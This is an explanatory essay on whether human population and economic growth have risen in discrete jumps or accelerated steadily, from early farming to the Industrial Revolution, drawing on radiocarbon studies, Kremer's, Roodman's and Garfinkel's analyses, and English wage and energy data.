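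Some researchers doubt that the early declines were steep. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* estimates that populations in central Europe and southern Scandinavia rose without a sharp drop after farming arrived. It places a major increase much later, in the late fourth and early third millennia BC, and links that growth to wheels, wagons and better ploughing.

Growth was uneven in China as well. The review *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* reports that the population of the Central Plains rose between 6000 and 5600 BC, apparently declined for about a thousand years from 5400 BC, and grew rapidly again from 3500 BC. In northern China overall, however, the number of settlements increased roughly exponentially over the Neolithic.

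### The same slow growth among foragers

Zahid and colleagues compared the long-run population growth of farmers and foragers. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the number of foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew by 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Earlier studies had found about the same rate in Australia, in North America as a whole, and in Europe, where people were adopting farming or already lived by it. The researchers conclude that farming did not cause a lasting rise in population growth. They propose that something common to all humans, such as biology or the global climate, kept births and deaths close to balance.

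They also compared their result with published estimates of world population, which imply growth of 0.043% a year. This is a weak check because the prehistoric parts of such series are usually assumptions rather than measurements (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020, *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*).

The choice of period also matters. The forager population of Wyoming and Colorado, the best-measured in the comparison, did not keep growing at 0.04%. Growth stopped about 6,000 years ago, and the number of radiocarbon dates later fell. Zahid and colleagues left those years out of their fit because emigration might explain the change, and the wider North American data show no similar stall.

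Silva and Vander Linden repeated the analysis for Europe and the Near East and also found steady growth, of 0.044% a year, or 0.034% after correcting for decay. They saw no lasting break when farming arrived. Significant booms appeared in the Balkans, the Adriatic, central Europe, and Britain and Ireland, where foragers had been few. In the western Mediterranean and southern Scandinavia, where foragers were more numerous, the population roughly followed their earlier trend.

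Tallavaara and Jørgensen question what these long-run rates measure. Forager populations studied in recent times often grow by 1% to 2% a year, and at 1% a group of 100 people would become billions in less than 2,000 years. Tax records of the Sámi, who at the time lived mainly by hunting and fishing in northern Scandinavia, suggest that forager populations had periods of rapid growth and sudden crashes. Between the 1550s and the 1750s, the Sámi population at times grew by 1% to 3% a year. In one Finnish region it fell steeply around 1650, after a period of fast growth, while communities complained of hunger and a lack of game.

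Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether archaeologists could detect such swings by simulating a forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years and drawing 5,000 radiocarbon dates from it. The resulting curve followed only the long-run average and did not show the swings. They argue that for foragers this average depends on how much food the environment provides. If they are right, growth of 0.04% a year reflects how quickly the limit on population was rising, and we can infer very little from it about births and deaths.

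Their argument also suggests that farmers may have stood out mainly because their populations could keep growing for longer before they ran short of food. Forager populations could grow as fast as those of early farmers, at least for a few decades. The high rates in the table below all come from short periods.

| Population | Length of period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Aché foragers, 1930–1970 | 40 years | 2% |
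| Agta foragers, 1950–1965 | 15 years | 1.4% |
| European regions after farming arrived | 420 years | 0.17% |
| The same regions, growth and decline together | 1,260 years | 0.04% |
| Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado | 7,000 years | 0.04% |
| Europe and the Near East, foragers and farmers | about 7,000 years | 0.03–0.04% |

The fourth row is calculated from the figures of Downey and colleagues. Growth of 0.172% a year for 420 years and decline of 0.024% a year for 840 years average out to growth of 0.041% a year. The strongest evidence for a surge and the strongest evidence against a lasting change are therefore consistent over the long run. But forager populations in the same part of Europe had grown by only about 0.012% a year before farming arrived, so growth over the whole cycle was still faster than before.

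### A jump in level

A surge followed by a return to slow growth would be a jump in the level of population. For example, if a population that normally grows by 0.04% a year grows by 1% a year for 300 years, it becomes about 20 times as large.

The European data limit how large such a jump can have been. If the 20-fold burst happened within a 6,000-year period, average growth over the whole period would be 0.09% a year, about twice the rate found in the radiocarbon studies. A rise that large can't have happened across the whole continent and lasted, unless the count of radiocarbon dates missed much of it.

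Growth could have jumped in thinly populated areas with little effect on the continent's average. If a region with 5% of the continent's people grew 20-fold while the rest stayed the same, the total would only about double, adding about 0.01 percentage points to average annual growth over 6,000 years. This fits with Silva and Vander Linden's finding that booms occurred where there had been few foragers.

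The count may also have missed part of the rise because farmers lived in larger settlements. If a village had four times as many people as a forager camp, switching completely from camps to villages would add about 0.02 percentage points to average annual growth over 6,000 years, though this addition would come from a one-time change.

Freeman and colleagues have a model that explains how one-time gains can still add up to long-run growth. In its simplest form, the yearly change in a population p is

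r × p − S × p² / K,

where r is the fastest possible growth rate, K is how much food the land can provide, and S is the cost of living together in larger groups. Growth stops when p reaches r × K / S. If a new crop doubles K, the population starts growing again until it too has doubled, and then growth stops once more. For long-run growth of 0.04% a year, K would have to double about every 1,700 years.

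In this model, farming would have raised long-run growth only if it led people to make further improvements more often. In *The long-term expansion and recession of human populations* (2024), Freeman, Robinson and colleagues similarly argue that successive innovations can sustain growth for thousands of years but eventually run out, often leaving populations vulnerable to large declines. They found that shifts towards producing and eating more carbohydrates brought repeated waves of growth and a greater risk of such declines.

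### When did growth speed up?

The population can't have grown by 0.04% a year throughout human history, because over 100,000 years that rate would multiply it by more than 200 million billion. Zahid and colleagues note that working backwards at this rate from about a billion people in 1800 leaves only a few individuals around 50,000 years ago, which they consider consistent with the very small African population of the time.

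Steady growth of 0.04% a year fits the period in between much less well. At that rate, the whole world would have had only about 45,000 people 25,000 years before 1800, when humans already lived in Africa, Europe, Asia and Australia. De Long's figures imply more than three million. The two estimates are much closer for around 10,000 BC, when steady growth implies nine million people and De Long has four million, which is within the margin of error. If these figures are even roughly right, growth must have been far slower during the Ice Age and sped up around its end.

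The better climate could have caused this by itself. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* argues that the new conditions favoured eating more plants in general, and that both foragers and farmers slowly moved in that direction. Farming's own effect on population is then hard to detect until several thousand years later. If growth took 5,000 years to rise from a doubling every 60,000 years to one every 1,700 years, it would still count as a jump, since 5,000 years is only about 8% of the earlier doubling time. But the climate would have caused the jump, rather than a new way of producing.

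The Near East provides the best evidence that farming mattered too. Silva and Vander Linden found that before farming, populations in the Levant and Anatolia (now mostly Turkey) grew by only 0.0035% and 0.011% a year, and those figures would be close to zero after correcting for decay. Populations then began to rise steadily, especially in Anatolia. If a warmer climate had been enough, we would expect forager populations there to have started growing without farming.

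The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado may be a special case, because people had reached the Americas fairly recently and were still filling an almost empty continent. If so, the equal growth rates of American foragers and European farmers would be partly a coincidence. The Near Eastern evidence suggests that growth did rise where farming began, but gradually. Silva and Vander Linden describe a constant increase over a long time, with no sudden upswing as people domesticated plants and animals.

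### Where farmers met foragers

How quickly farming changed total population also depended on how farmers affected the foragers around them. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues studied this with a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey or for species that compete for food. Call the number of foragers H and the number of farmers F. In simplified notation, the model is

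yearly change in H = g × H × (1 − H/K) − d × H × F

yearly change in F = h × F × (1 − F/L) + e × d × H × F − c × H × F.

The first term in each line is the group's growth, which slows as the group approaches the largest population its way of life can support, K for foragers and L for farmers. The terms with H × F are the effects of contact, which increase with the size of both groups. Contact removes foragers at rate d, through violence, disease, loss of hunting grounds or departure from the area. It also removes farmers at rate c. The number e determines how many foragers become farmers, and h includes farmers arriving from elsewhere.

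The researchers ran the model many thousands of times with different values and kept the versions that best reproduced the radiocarbon dates from three places. In those versions, each place started with about one farmer for every seven foragers.

| Region | Farmers outnumber foragers after | Foragers disappear after |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 years | 341 years |
| Kyushu | 417 years | 523 years |
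| Denmark | 458 years | 735 years |

Based on these figures, the ratio of farmers to foragers grew by about 1.2% a year in Iberia and by 0.4% to 0.5% in Denmark and on Kyushu. The Iberian result fits archaeologists' earlier view that the shift there took at most 400 years. In Denmark, foragers survived to the end of the period in more than half of the successful runs. On Kyushu, the foragers' decline at first contributed more to the shift than the farmers' growth, which was slower than in Europe.

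The exact dates are less certain than the table suggests. The researchers fitted the model to only 58 to 102 radiocarbon dates per region, and quite different combinations of growth, migration and conflict matched those dates about equally well. In fitting the model to these regions, they also considered only outcomes in which farming survived, so the results don't show how often it failed.

Farmers and foragers clearly competed for land, which supports treating them as rivals, as Hanson does with a CES power of 2.4. But the model of contact between the two groups is not independent evidence of rivalry, because it caps the gain in farmers at 30% of the foragers lost through contact. Contact therefore always reduces the total population in the model.

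Farming and foraging could also support each other. Foragers in northern Europe traded with farmers to the south, and Silva and Vander Linden thought that local foragers there took up crops and livestock with only limited immigration. More recent studies of ancient DNA, cited by Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues, suggest that incoming farmers played the larger part in Denmark. In the long mixed phases elsewhere, the same families probably planted some crops and gathered the rest of their food, so knowledge of plants, storage and tools would have helped with both. A single CES power can hardly describe both these families and the farmers who drove foragers off their land.

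Foragers sometimes survived beside farmers for much longer than the model implies. The simulation in *Ancient mitochondrial diversity reveals population homogeneity in Neolithic Greece* matched the DNA samples from central Europe only if foragers remained there until 4,400 years ago, about three thousand years after the first farms.

Where farmers replaced foragers, they usually did so within a few centuries, but farming took about 4,000 years to spread across Europe. The 2,400-year world transition in Hanson's fit may therefore reflect how slowly farming spread more than how quickly it took over once it arrived.

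## Ten thousand years of farming: was growth already speeding up?

For several thousand years before the Industrial Revolution, most people lived by farming. If growth came in separate modes, it should have stayed roughly level throughout that time, at about 0.08% a year in Hanson's fit. If it accelerated steadily because larger populations had more ideas, it should have risen many times over before the Industrial Revolution, since the world had about a hundred times as many people in 1500 as in 10,000 BC. Growth since 1800 can't show which view is right, because both sides agree that it rose then.

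### More people, more ideas

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) presents a short model of steadily accelerating growth. It starts from the fact that an idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. Any number of families can copy the design of a plough, even though two families can't use the same plough at once. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

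Write A for the level of technology and p for the population, and hold the amount of land fixed. Output is then

Y = A × p^α

where α is below 1, because each extra worker has less land to work with. Income per person is A × p^(α − 1). In a Malthusian economy it always returns to the same level, so the population must grow whenever technology improves:

growth of p = (growth of A) / (1 − α)

The number 1 − α is land's share of output, which Kremer puts at a third at most. The improvements in technology come from the people themselves:

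growth of A = g × p

where g is how much each person adds to the growth rate of technology. Together the two equations give

growth of p = g × p / (1 − α).

The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. If 200 million people increase by 0.1% a year, 400 million will increase by 0.2%, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, the one after that 250, and all the later ones together another 250, so the population would reach infinity after 2,000 years. Kremer does not expect this pattern to continue, because people have fewer children once they become rich enough.

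The Malthusian part of the model has some independent support. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries and found that before industrialization, better technology led to larger populations but not much richer ones.

The equation for ideas is more open to doubt. Crowding could make people poorer, and poorer people might invent less. Kremer calculates that extra people would reduce the total number of inventions only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. Each invention might also add a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Population growth would then rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population, which is slower but still hyperbolic.

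Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, finds the explanation too simple. Taken literally, it implies that a world of foragers as populous as ours would improve its technology as fast as we do. He admits that this reading is unfair to the theory, but he doubts that institutions, culture and sources of energy are minor details. Roodman replies that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that these too may improve faster when more societies try different arrangements.

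### The fit to world population

Kremer compared population with its growth rate in 37 periods since one million BC. On average, each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster, and differences in population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Three other published population series gave similar results.

The growth rates in the table below come from Kremer's population figures. The last column is the population at the start of each period multiplied by his estimate of 0.52 percentage points per billion people.

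| Period | Population at the start | Yearly growth | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 million | 0.06% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BC–year 1 | 50 million | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| 1500–1700 | 425 million | 0.18% | 0.22% |
| 1700–1800 | 610 million | 0.39% | 0.32% |
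| 1950–1960 | 2.5 billion | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The line fits reasonably well from 1500 onward and badly before the year 1. If the population had followed it from 10,000 BC, the world would have had only 5 million people in the year 1, not 170 million. The overall fit is still good because the method minimises absolute errors, and a miss of 0.05 percentage points is tiny beside modern growth of 2%. Kremer defends this choice by arguing that early growth was certainly tiny, however uncertain the population figures are. He suggests that the settlement of new land and biological evolution may account for the extra early growth.

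Kremer also averages population growth over long periods. He gets less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Growth therefore seems to have sped up well before industry, but the last increase depends entirely on the slow growth before 5000 BC. From 5000 BC to the year 1, the same figures give 0.071% a year, almost the same rate as in the next 1,600 years. The population became 34 times as large between 5000 BC and the year 1, so by Kremer's theory its growth rate should have risen about 34-fold.

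### Regions the sea cut off

Kremer also has evidence that does not depend on growth rates. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea flooded land bridges and almost ended contact between several parts of the world. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Columbus reconnected them.

| Region | Land (km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
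|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 million | 407 million | 4.9 |
| The Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.4 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Flinders Island | about 680 | none | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while the mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. According to Kremer, the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order at random.

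One in 24 is suggestive, but the regions differed in more than size. Much of Australia is desert, for example, and people reached the Americas late. The comparison also can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly, because large regions would also be ahead if large populations were more likely to stumble on a new growth mode, as Hanson suggested.

Stagnant living standards do not decisively refute Kremer either. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) presents a growth model in which income per person barely changes for thousands of years, despite better technology and many more people, and then rises sharply.

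### Adding chance

A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, and if growth depends on size, it also changes growth from then on. Kremer's statistics leave out this knock-on effect. Roodman includes it with a model that is, in simplified form,

growth of Y = s × Y^B + d + random shocks

where Y is gross world product, s sets the overall pace and d allows for steady losses, such as forgotten techniques. The exponent B decides the shape of history. At 0 growth is exponential, at 1 it is proportional to output as in Kremer's theory, and at any value above 0 output tends to reach infinity at a finite date.

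Using output from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. He also ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BC many times. In one set of twenty simulated histories, runaway growth began by 3000 BC in one and still had not begun by AD 5000 in others. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

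The Industrial Revolution fits Roodman's model less well. When Roodman used only the data up to 1700 to simulate the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. One such result would be only mildly surprising, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of what earlier data implied. Roodman takes the three results together as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern.

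### The runaway date

In half of the simulations starting from 2019 output, output becomes infinite by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Errors in the early data change this date little. When Roodman raised and lowered all the old figures in line with their margins of error, the date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Other choices matter more. Using yearly instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 moves the date to 2073, and fitting the model to population instead of output moves it to 2175.

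The date also depends on growth returning immediately to the fitted trend. Roodman's estimates imply that an economy as large as the world's in 2019 would grow about 7% a year, twice the actual rate of 3.5% in the 2010s. If growth instead started from that actual rate and accelerated with the same exponent, output would reach infinity around 2070.

An earlier forecast gives reason to doubt such dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population and projected that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were probably joking about the day, but the curve fitted the data well. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year only eight years later, and had halved by 2020.

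Roodman treats infinite output in a model as a sign that the model has left the range in which it works, not as a forecast for 2047 or any other year. In reality, innovations take time to spread, people adapt to new circumstances, and the earth receives a limited amount of energy. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, simulated output rose sharply and then collapsed.

He concludes that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. He also concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could shrink drastically as well as expand.

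Part of his reason is theoretical. Standard growth models produce steady growth because they assume that technology improves at a steady rate. Suppose instead that people invest output in technology as well as in labour, machines and skills, and that all four start at 1 and produce an output of 1. If each doubles, the extra labour, machines and skills double output, and the better technology doubles it again, to 4. People then have four times as much to invest, so each of the four rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. This argument shows only that growth can accelerate, and data are needed to tell whether it did before industry.

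### A single paragraph

As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer took them from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. De Long used Kremer's figures, and Roodman used the atlas. For the time before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose in step with population between the few dates that have estimates, so his output series for that period mostly reflects population. He took his income estimates from Angus Maddison, who, according to Newberry, had relied heavily on the same atlas for populations before 1500.

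Kremer argued that errors in the data would work against his theory. If someone underestimates the population at one date, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations will seem to grow quickly. McEvedy and Jones also seem to have pictured population rising after a great invention and then levelling off. That picture would favour separate modes over Kremer's theory, so the figures are a poor basis for choosing between the two.

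Garfinkel then asked what the figures would show if they were accurate. He estimated the exponent b in

growth of p = a × p^b

on data starting in 10,000 BC, adding one date at a time. The estimate did not differ significantly from 0, which means a constant growth rate, until about 1750. With data up to 1700, its range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer periods more weight, the exponent was above 0 for most of the time, but this depended on the single period from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming was beginning. Without that period the result disappeared.

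Data from the industrial period can't support the theory, because any lasting rise in growth makes b positive. Suppose a population of 20 million in 5000 BC grows by 0.05% a year until 1700, then by 1% a year until 2000. It reaches 107 million halfway through the first period and 2.55 billion halfway through the second. Between those two points, the population becomes 24 times as large and its growth rate 20 times as high, which implies an exponent of 0.94. That is close to Kremer's value of 1, even though the growth rate was constant within each period.

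One of Roodman's two replies in the discussion of Garfinkel's study is that Garfinkel mostly tested whether the exponent is exactly 1, even though any positive exponent leads to runaway growth. Garfinkel agreed that it matters more whether the exponent is positive. His range for the data up to 1700 rules out Kremer's value of 1, but it includes milder acceleration, and its upper end nearly reaches Roodman's 0.55.

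Kremer, unlike Hanson, checked whether the errors are independent. The checks are only partly reassuring. The Durbin–Watson statistic, a common measure, is near 2 when errors are independent, but it is 0.84 in one of Kremer's main regressions. Roodman's own model fails a similar test.

### Counting in years or in doublings

Christiano largely accepts the criticism of the data and shows how much depends on the population estimate for the year 1. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous ten thousand years, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth, which is quite plausible, and the evidence of acceleration disappears. An error of that size is well within the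 75% margin that Roodman adopts for the year 1.

Radiocarbon studies of early farmers and foragers also suggest that growth was not yet speeding up. They put long-run population growth at about 0.04% a year, which matches Kremer's figure for the first millennium AD, though Christiano distrusts population estimates based on radiocarbon dates.

He still considers steady acceleration more likely, for reasons that don't depend on ancient data. He thinks a growth rate that rises continuously, with random ups and downs, is a simpler assumption than two sudden changes, and it needs fewer adjustable numbers. He suspects that we take two jumps seriously mainly because we grew up with the idea of two revolutions. That idea rests on much the same guesswork as the population figures, so trusting one and dismissing the other would be inconsistent. Garfinkel replies that historians rely on much more than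 estimates of world output, though he concedes that they disagree about much.

Christiano also measures history in doublings instead of years. In Roodman's series, output doubled about 7.4 times between 10,000 BC and 1500, and 8.1 times between 1500 and 2019. If the chance of acceleration depends on how much the economy has grown, the last five centuries contain more evidence than the eleven millennia before them. They are also much better documented, and growth accelerated during most of them. On this view, a thousand years of flat growth in antiquity is weak evidence about whether growth accelerates, because the economy hardly doubled in that time.

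The right way to count depends on the question. For extrapolating growth, there is good reason to use all the data and give recent doublings full weight. But Kremer also offers an explanation of the Industrial Revolution, and his theory differs from its rivals mainly in what it implies about the period before it. Garfinkel argues that only data from that earlier period are relevant to judging the explanation. He adds that the acceleration after 1500 owed a lot to the spread of maize and potatoes from the Americas, which happened only once.

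Even if growth has not accelerated steadily, Garfinkel does not think another speed-up is unlikely. If growth has instead jumped twice, he would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%.

### Searching for sudden doublings

AI Impacts searched for doublings that were not preceded by a doubling over four times as many years. In smooth hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and with an exponent of 0.55, about two-thirds as long. The exponent would have to be above 2 for a doubling to take less than a quarter as long as the one before. Every case the search finds therefore departs from smooth acceleration, through either a jump or a large random swing.

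The two cases that AI Impacts found overlap with the beginnings of farming and may well be one event, so they support one jump at most. AI Impacts has marked its spreadsheet as temporarily wrong, but Roodman's slightly different series gives the same two cases. No doubling after 3000 BC in these figures was sudden enough to count. The closest began in 1870 and took about 33 years, following a doubling that took about a century. That change is sharper than either exponent implies, but well short of the fourfold threshold.

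### Booms that ended

World totals can hide fast growth in particular places. According to the McEvedy and Jones atlas, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty. That is 0.35% a year, nearly as fast as the world's population grew in the eighteenth century. Garfinkel cites estimates that Song China made about as much iron and steel as Europe did in 1700, and that its income per person in 1000 about equalled England's in 1700. He thinks the Roman world, Han China and the Abbasid Caliphate (the Islamic empire ruled from Baghdad) may have had similar booms.

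None of these booms led to lasting rapid growth, and how we interpret them depends on why they ended. If disasters ended them, underlying growth may have been speeding up until bad luck set it back, but if the booms used up their own sources of growth, they were jumps in level.

Disasters clearly affected population growth. Kremer records that the Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's people, and the fall of the Ming dynasty cost China another 20 million between 1600 and 1650. By 1600, before the Ming fell, China's population had reached 160 million. It had grown 0.2% a year from the low point of 1300, but only 0.08% a year from the peak of 1200. Neither rate shows how fast China would have grown in peace, because the first includes the recovery from the conquests and the second also includes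 the losses.

The economic historian Anton Howes gives a reason to expect booms to fade even without a disaster. Each improvement brings a limited gain. A better plough adds nothing further once every farm has it, a ruler can't cut tariffs below zero, and a conqueror runs out of land to conquer. Another participant notes that many of the great booms followed political unification, which brought another one-time gain by creating larger markets.

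China's growth before 1800 fits this description. Garfinkel attributes much of it to American crops, better-connected markets, rice paddies that farmers made from marshes, and an early-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam. New machines and methods seem to have mattered less. This fits poorly with Kremer's theory, although a new kind of rice is also an idea that people can copy.

The eighteenth-century boom is a better test than the Song because no conquest cut it short. By the figures Christiano uses, China's population more than doubled in about a hundred years, as farmers planted maize and potatoes on land unsuited to rice or wheat. But in estimates Garfinkel cites, income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, and the industrial part of the economy shrank by half. Very fast population growth had not brought more invention or industry, and by the early nineteenth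 century overcrowding and damage to the land were pushing China towards decline.

### Was China close to industrialising?

Christiano at first read the same population figures as a sign that China's growth was speeding up too, and that China would probably have had its own industrial revolution within a few centuries of Europe's. Garfinkel replied that almost all economic historians disagree. They see no increase in invention in China during this period, and many doubt that anywhere outside Britain and its neighbours was about to industrialise.

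Garfinkel also asks why, if population drives invention, industry began in a country with about a thirtieth of China's people. Kremer would answer that ideas travel, so his theory applies to the world as a whole and to regions without contact, but not to comparisons between connected countries. Garfinkel thinks something else must have been holding growth back. He notes that South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for long periods because of differences in institutions, not in the number of potential inventors.

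Christiano accepted that the eighteenth-century surge was probably a blip, but this changed his view very little. He thinks China would have had a good chance of innovating and growing rapidly again within 500 years, and if not, then within the next 500. Most historians would take such a long delay to mean that China was nowhere near industrialising. In Roodman's model it would be ordinary random variation, since Christiano guesses that a forecast made in the year 1000 would have missed the date of the Industrial Revolution by 500 to 1,000 years in either direction.

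A theory that allows for so much luck is hard to refute with the history of one country. The usable population records go back little more than two thousand years, or only four or five periods of that length.

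## The Industrial Revolution in England and its spread

The Industrial Revolution, the change from farms and hand tools to factories, machines and coal, began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. It is far better documented than the start of farming. English wage records go back to the thirteenth century and good population figures to 1540, so economists can measure for England much of what they have to guess for the world as a whole. Most now think growth sped up over two centuries or more, not in a few decades around 1800.

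### Productivity from wages and population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 mainly from wages and population. Because land is fixed, wages fall as the population grows. If wages rise without a fall in population, workers must have become more productive. In the simplest version of the model,

log of wages = constant + log of productivity − α × log of population

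where wages mean what a day's pay can buy and α is how strongly crowding lowers them. Once we know wages, population and α, productivity is the remainder.

To estimate α, the researchers needed a population change that the economy had not caused. They used the Black Death of 1348, which they estimate reduced the population by about a third. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and found an α of 0.70, which means that a 10% smaller population raised wages by about 8%. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 capped wages at their pre-plague level.

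Repeated plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered, and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, however, wages and population began to rise together.

The table gives average productivity growth per decade in three versions of the model.

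| What the model includes | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Land, labour and capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| The same, with land mattering less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Growth of 5% a decade is only about 0.5% a year, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8% a decade. The estimate of zero growth before 1600 is also approximate. Kremer's population figures imply that productivity grew by about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is consistent with the English data.

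The results can't show whether growth rose in steps or gradually, because the model allows only steps. It lets average productivity growth change twice, once in 1810 and once at some date between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date for the earlier change is 1600, but the simplest version of the model gives a 41% chance that it came after 1640.

Wages are also an imperfect guide to what workers produced. The estimates would not change if employers always paid workers the same fraction of the value of their work, but if workers became freer to bargain, their rising pay would look like rising productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues think this happened too slowly to matter much. People may also have worked more days a year after 1600. Allowing for that raises the two growth rates to 3% and 6% a decade.

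### Why land came to matter less

The choice between 16% and 5% a decade depends on land. In the full model, land, capital and labour each have a weight, which is the percentage by which output would rise with 1% more of that input. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's weight fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. They infer this largely from rents, which rose only modestly after 1760 even though the amount of labour and capital rose enormously. If land had remained as important as before, it would have become very expensive.

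A fall in land's weight speeds up growth even if productivity stays the same. Suppose labour and capital both grow by 20% a decade while the amount of land is fixed. Output then grows by 8.7% a decade if land's weight is 0.54, and by 13.8% if it is 0.29. A model that keeps the weight at 0.54 counts the difference as productivity growth, which is why it shows such a large break in 1810.

Coal was probably the main reason for the change. Before people burned coal on a large scale, they got most of their energy from firewood, draught animals and human muscle, all of which need land for trees, fodder or food. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated how much energy England and Wales used from each source. The table shows his estimates in petajoules, with all sources except coal combined.

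| | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| All other sources | 58 | 85 | 90 | 108 | 146 |
| Coal's share | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |
| Yearly growth of the total since the previous date | – | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

Total energy use grew faster partly because coal, the faster-growing source, came to supply most of it, as farming had come to supply most food. But growth in coal use also rose, from about 1% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century to almost 3% in the first half of the nineteenth. Replacing the coal used in 1850 with wood would have taken about 75 times as much firewood as people burned in 1700.

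Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, before there was a practical steam engine. But the model holds land's weight constant until 1760 because the capital figures start only then. Some of the estimated productivity growth in the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries may therefore also have come from a falling dependence on land.

Bouscasse and colleagues accept that the whole effect of coal could be called a rise in productivity, since the steam engine was a new technology. Their result is still useful because it separates two ways growth can speed up. People can improve their methods faster, or they can remove something that limited what their existing methods and workers could produce. In nineteenth-century England, much of the faster growth seems to have come from removing the limit set by land.

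### How a booming industry can leave the total almost unchanged

Older accounts described a much more abrupt revolution. In the 1960s the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output grew very fast in the early nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley cut those estimates sharply in the 1980s. In *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2019) reports that the old estimates put productivity growth between 1801 and 1830 at 1.3% a year, compared with 0.19% in the new ones. The figures differ partly because Deane and Cole used an unsuitable price index to correct incomes for inflation.

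Cotton shows why growth could be so slow in an age of famous inventions. To use invented figures, suppose cotton makes up 1% of a country's output and grows by 7% a year, while everything else grows by 0.7%. Total output then grows by only about 0.76% a year.

| Year | Cotton output (start = 1) | Cotton's share of output | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 3% | 0.9% |
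| 40 | 15 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 60 | 58 | 28% | 2.5% |

After 40 years, cotton output is fifteen times as large, but total growth has risen by only about half a percentage point. Even this increase is too high, because the table keeps prices fixed. Machines made cotton goods cheaper, so the industry's share of the value of output would have risen more slowly.

The economist Walther Hoffmann made a large error of this kind in an early index of industrial output. According to Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, he had figures for industries that accounted for only 56% of industrial output. He increased all their weights in proportion to cover the rest, which nearly doubled the weights of cotton and iron. If cotton and iron made up 10% of industry and grew by 6% a year, while the rest grew by 1%, industry as a whole would grow by 1.5%,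 but Hoffmann's method would give 1.9%. Crafts and Harley instead increased only the weights of the other, slower industries.

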